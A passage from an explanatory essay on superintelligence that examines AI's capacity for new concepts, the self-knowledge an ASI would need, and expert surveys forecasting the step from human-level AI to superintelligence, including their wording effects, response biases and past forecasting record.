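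Both results disproved conjectures that had stood for about 80 years or more, so learning from human work doesn't confine AI to what people already believe. But neither result required a new basic concept. People had already defined points, distances, polynomials and determinants, and a counterexample is a new object of a familiar kind. The philosopher Margaret Boden calls this exploratory creativity, which means finding something new within an existing space of ideas. She distinguishes it from combinational creativity, which joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, and transformative creativity, which creates a new space. Genewein and colleagues place AI's achievements so far mostly in the first two categories, and the two disproofs belong there too.

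Even so, they are weak evidence for an abstraction barrier, because any conjecture has to be stated in existing concepts. A better test would be whether an AI can propose a definition that mathematicians adopt because it makes many other problems easier. Even that might not satisfy everyone, since every new definition in mathematics combines older terms. A group, one of the central ideas of modern algebra, is a set with an operation that obeys a few simple rules. Einstein's theory of gravity was revolutionary, but it used a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had developed decades earlier. If combinations like these count as new concepts, then a system can produce very important ones by recombining old ideas.

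### Which kind of self-awareness an ASI would need

An ASI would need to know what it can do. Otherwise it would waste effort on problems it couldn't solve and act on answers it should have doubted. This knowledge could be in a separate program that tracks how often the system succeeds at each kind of task. An ASI would also need to know enough about its situation to plan and to notice when its circumstances change.

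Reporting internal states is much less important for performance. Singh and colleagues point out that people are poor at it and often invent explanations for their own behavior. People can still do science despite this. To improve its own network, an AI could study its activations with the kind of outside program that Rubin and colleagues used, which was more accurate than the model's own answers. Honest and accurate self-reports would be more valuable to the people overseeing an ASI, who need to know why it is doing something.

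There is no good evidence that an ASI would need conscious experience. An ASI would need it if forming useful new concepts required conscious experience, but neither the thought experiment nor the disproofs show that it does. Even if Lerchner is right that programs can't be conscious, a program that far exceeded people in virtually every domain would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

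## What surveys of experts show

In surveys, AI researchers usually estimate when AI will match people. In a few, they also suppose that human-level AI exists and estimate the chance that far better AI would follow within a few years or decades. Their answers are only opinions, but they show how much experts disagree.

### Estimates for the step beyond human level

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents estimated how soon after such a machine existed there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

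| Group | Invited | Replied | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 5% | 50% |
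| All | 549 | 170 | 10% | 75% |

The overall figure of 75 percent is higher than the median in three of the four groups. Participants in the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies and were much more confident than the other groups. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only the 29 most-cited authors were leading experts in AI. The median answer in that group was a 50 percent chance of superintelligence within 30 years.

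*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of a much larger group, conducted in October 2023. The survey went to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 replied. To keep it short, most questions went to a random subset of respondents, so only about 300 answered those about what follows human-level AI. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would be "vastly better" than humans was 10 percent within two years of human-level AI and 60 percent within 30 years.

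These figures look similar to Müller and Bostrom's, but the questions were different, and neither covered exactly the step from AGI to ASI. The later survey defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Such machines would already be far beyond a typical human, so the remaining step is only from better than human workers to vastly better. Müller and Bostrom's step starts much lower, but it ends at superhuman performance in most professions rather than in virtually all domains.

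Grace and colleagues also asked how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion is to be broadly correct. In their version, if AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument a 41 to 60 percent chance.

Answers can vary widely around a median like that one. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports an earlier survey in the same series, conducted in 2016. Only 21 percent of respondents chose the middle option, that the odds were about even, while 29 percent thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct and 50 percent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

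The 2023 respondents thought a dramatic increase in the rate of technological progress was more likely than vastly better AI. They gave it a 20 percent probability within two years of human-level AI and 80 percent within 30 years. These views are consistent, because a huge number of AI workers might speed up technological progress without any of them becoming much more intelligent.

Respondents' views about past progress fit less easily with an explosion driven by software. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. Respondents thought a slower fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and less researcher effort or less progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. An explosion on fixed hardware would depend on those last two inputs. However, surprisingly many people answered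 0 or 100 percent, so Grace and colleagues suspect that some misunderstood the question.

### A 69-year gap between two wordings

Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when this would be true of every occupation, which the survey called "full automation of labor". The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would reach this level by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

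This is odd, because jobs are made up of tasks. If machines can do every task a surgeon does, they can do a surgeon's job, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. The gap appeared in more than one survey. It was 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but they suggest several possibilities. Before estimating a date for full automation, respondents considered four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named an occupation that they thought would be among the last automated. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of difficulties, such as physical work, that the phrase "every task" didn't bring to mind. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have estimated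 when businesses would replace their workers, although the instructions for both questions were to "think feasibility, not adoption".

The form of the question affected the answers even when the definitions were identical. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half estimated the chance within fixed numbers of years. The first group gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving within 17 years, while the second group gave it the same chance within 34 years.

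Question wording can make predictions about superintelligence contradictory. If high-level machine intelligence arrived in 2047, the median respondent would give a 60 percent chance of AI vastly better than humans by 2077. But respondents who were asked about occupations did not expect a 50 percent chance of machines that could do every job until 2116. The gap between an AGI date from one question and an ASI date from another may therefore reflect a difference in wording.

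There is no agreed test for AGI that a survey could ask about, so respondents have to fill in the details themselves, and readers of the results may fill them in differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organization RAND, makes two such mistakes. It attributes Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence to the survey by Grace and colleagues, and it describes full automation as requiring economic deployment, although the survey told respondents to ignore deployment.

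Experts also disagree about whether scientists will come to agree that AGI has been achieved. When Imagining the Digital Future, a research center at Elon University, asked 231 experts in 2023 whether there would be such a consensus by 2040, they split almost evenly.

### Whether current approaches could reach AGI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. According to The Decoder, 76 percent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling existing systems would lead to AGI. Fortune (2025) quotes the wording about scaling as "scaling up current approaches".

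Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the survey question as one about large language models. The question was about current approaches, which also include reinforcement learning and many systems that aren't language models, so the respondents were skeptical about a wider range of methods than the article reported.

The 76 percent figure may come from fewer people, though. The survey had 475 respondents, about 20 percent of them students, and they could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 percent answered the questions about reasoning, and 31 percent answered those about AI with physical bodies. If only 31 percent answered the question about scaling, the 76 percent would represent about 110 people.

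Many respondents seem to have expected a different kind of AI from today's reasoning models, which are still neural networks. Among those who answered the questions about reasoning, 61.8 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. The survey ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, before most of the rapid progress in reasoning models.

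If scaling can't produce AGI, it can't produce ASI by itself either, since ASI is more demanding. But someone could agree with the 76 percent and still expect ASI to follow soon after a new method produces AGI. The AAAI result is therefore evidence of doubts about scaling, and we can infer little from it about what would happen after AGI.

### Who answers and who doesn't

People who think superintelligence is a confused idea may not answer a survey about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questions, which he called biased and "a waste of time". Their invitation had mentioned that Bostrom would use the results in a book on superintelligence. Most people invited didn't reply, so Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them to find out what they thought, and three answered. The two from the most-cited group expected human-level AI earlier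 than their colleagues did, but three people are too few to show what the rest thought.

Grace and colleagues had a response rate of 15 percent. If 60 percent of those who replied held some opinion, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 9 to 94 percent, depending on the views of those who didn't reply. The true share is unlikely to be near either extreme. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague about the topic and offered $50 to attract people who weren't especially interested, and they found no sign of a large bias when they checked.

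Surveying more AI researchers wouldn't remove a bias they all share. People may enter the field because they expect it to succeed, and those who build AI know more about its present problems than about how technologies develop over decades. Professional forecasters know more about long-term development but less about AI itself. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each kind of expertise. They also cite a forecasting tournament in which experts and successful general forecasters still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion.

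### How expectations have changed

Forecast dates for human-level AI have generally moved much closer. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, as Sarma and colleagues report, though the site's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, moved his own estimate later, from about 2027 to about 2030, in late 2025.

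Expectations about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence changed much less between 2016 and 2023. The median estimate of the chance that vastly better AI would follow within two years of human-level AI was 10 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median for within 30 years rose from 50 percent in 2016 to 60 percent in 2022 and was the same in 2023. Researchers had thus become more confident that human-level AI was near, but not much more confident that superintelligence would quickly follow. The 2023 answers are a poor guide to what researchers think now, because they predate reasoning models and everything built on them.

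More recently, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers largely agreed that AI would get better at programming, mathematics and eventually AI development, until it could develop AI by itself. They disagreed about what would happen after that, which matters most for whether ASI follows.

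In 2023, by contrast, when Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be fully automatable, the most common category of answer was computer and mathematical work. The two groups aren't directly comparable, and 25 interviews can't establish what the whole field thinks. But it matters when AI becomes able to do AI research. If that is among the last jobs it can do, AI will already be better than people at nearly everything else when it takes over its own development. If it comes early, a feedback loop could begin while AI is still weak in other areas.

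Prominent people at rival companies building the most capable models also take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has among its authors OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark, as well as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. These authors aren't a representative sample of the field, however.

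Future surveys of published researchers may be less informative about the best systems, because academics may not have used them. Seventeen of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced programming or research abilities to themselves.

### The record of past forecasts

Nobody can check the forecasts about superintelligence yet, but some of the other forecasts can now be tested. In 2023, respondents gave AI an even chance of being able, within 27 years, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years later. Staff redirected the agents along the way, so the result might not strictly meet the condition of no further human input, but the forecast still looks far too cautious.

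Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which experts were divided over whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave it an 81 percent chance and another quarter gave it only 30 percent, although they all had access to the same papers and public models.

Older forecasts often erred in the other direction. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of when AI would reach human level, which found that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and those that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were asked. Because experts have been too optimistic at some times and too pessimistic at others, one can't correct a new forecast just by moving it earlier or later.

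Averaging many answers helps when people make different mistakes, but AI researchers read the same work and talk to each other, so they may make similar mistakes. Forecasts can also affect what they predict. If investors believe that AGI is near, they may pay for the computers that bring it nearer, while a government that believes the same forecast may slow development.

Sarma and colleagues recommend more forecasts of intermediate milestones and more questions about how events would change under particular conditions. For the step from AGI to ASI, researchers could ask forecasters how much faster algorithms will improve in the two years after AI agents take over 90 percent of a company's experiments, then check the answers against the company's records. Forecasters would start to build a track record on self-improvement before anyone had agreed on when AGI arrived.
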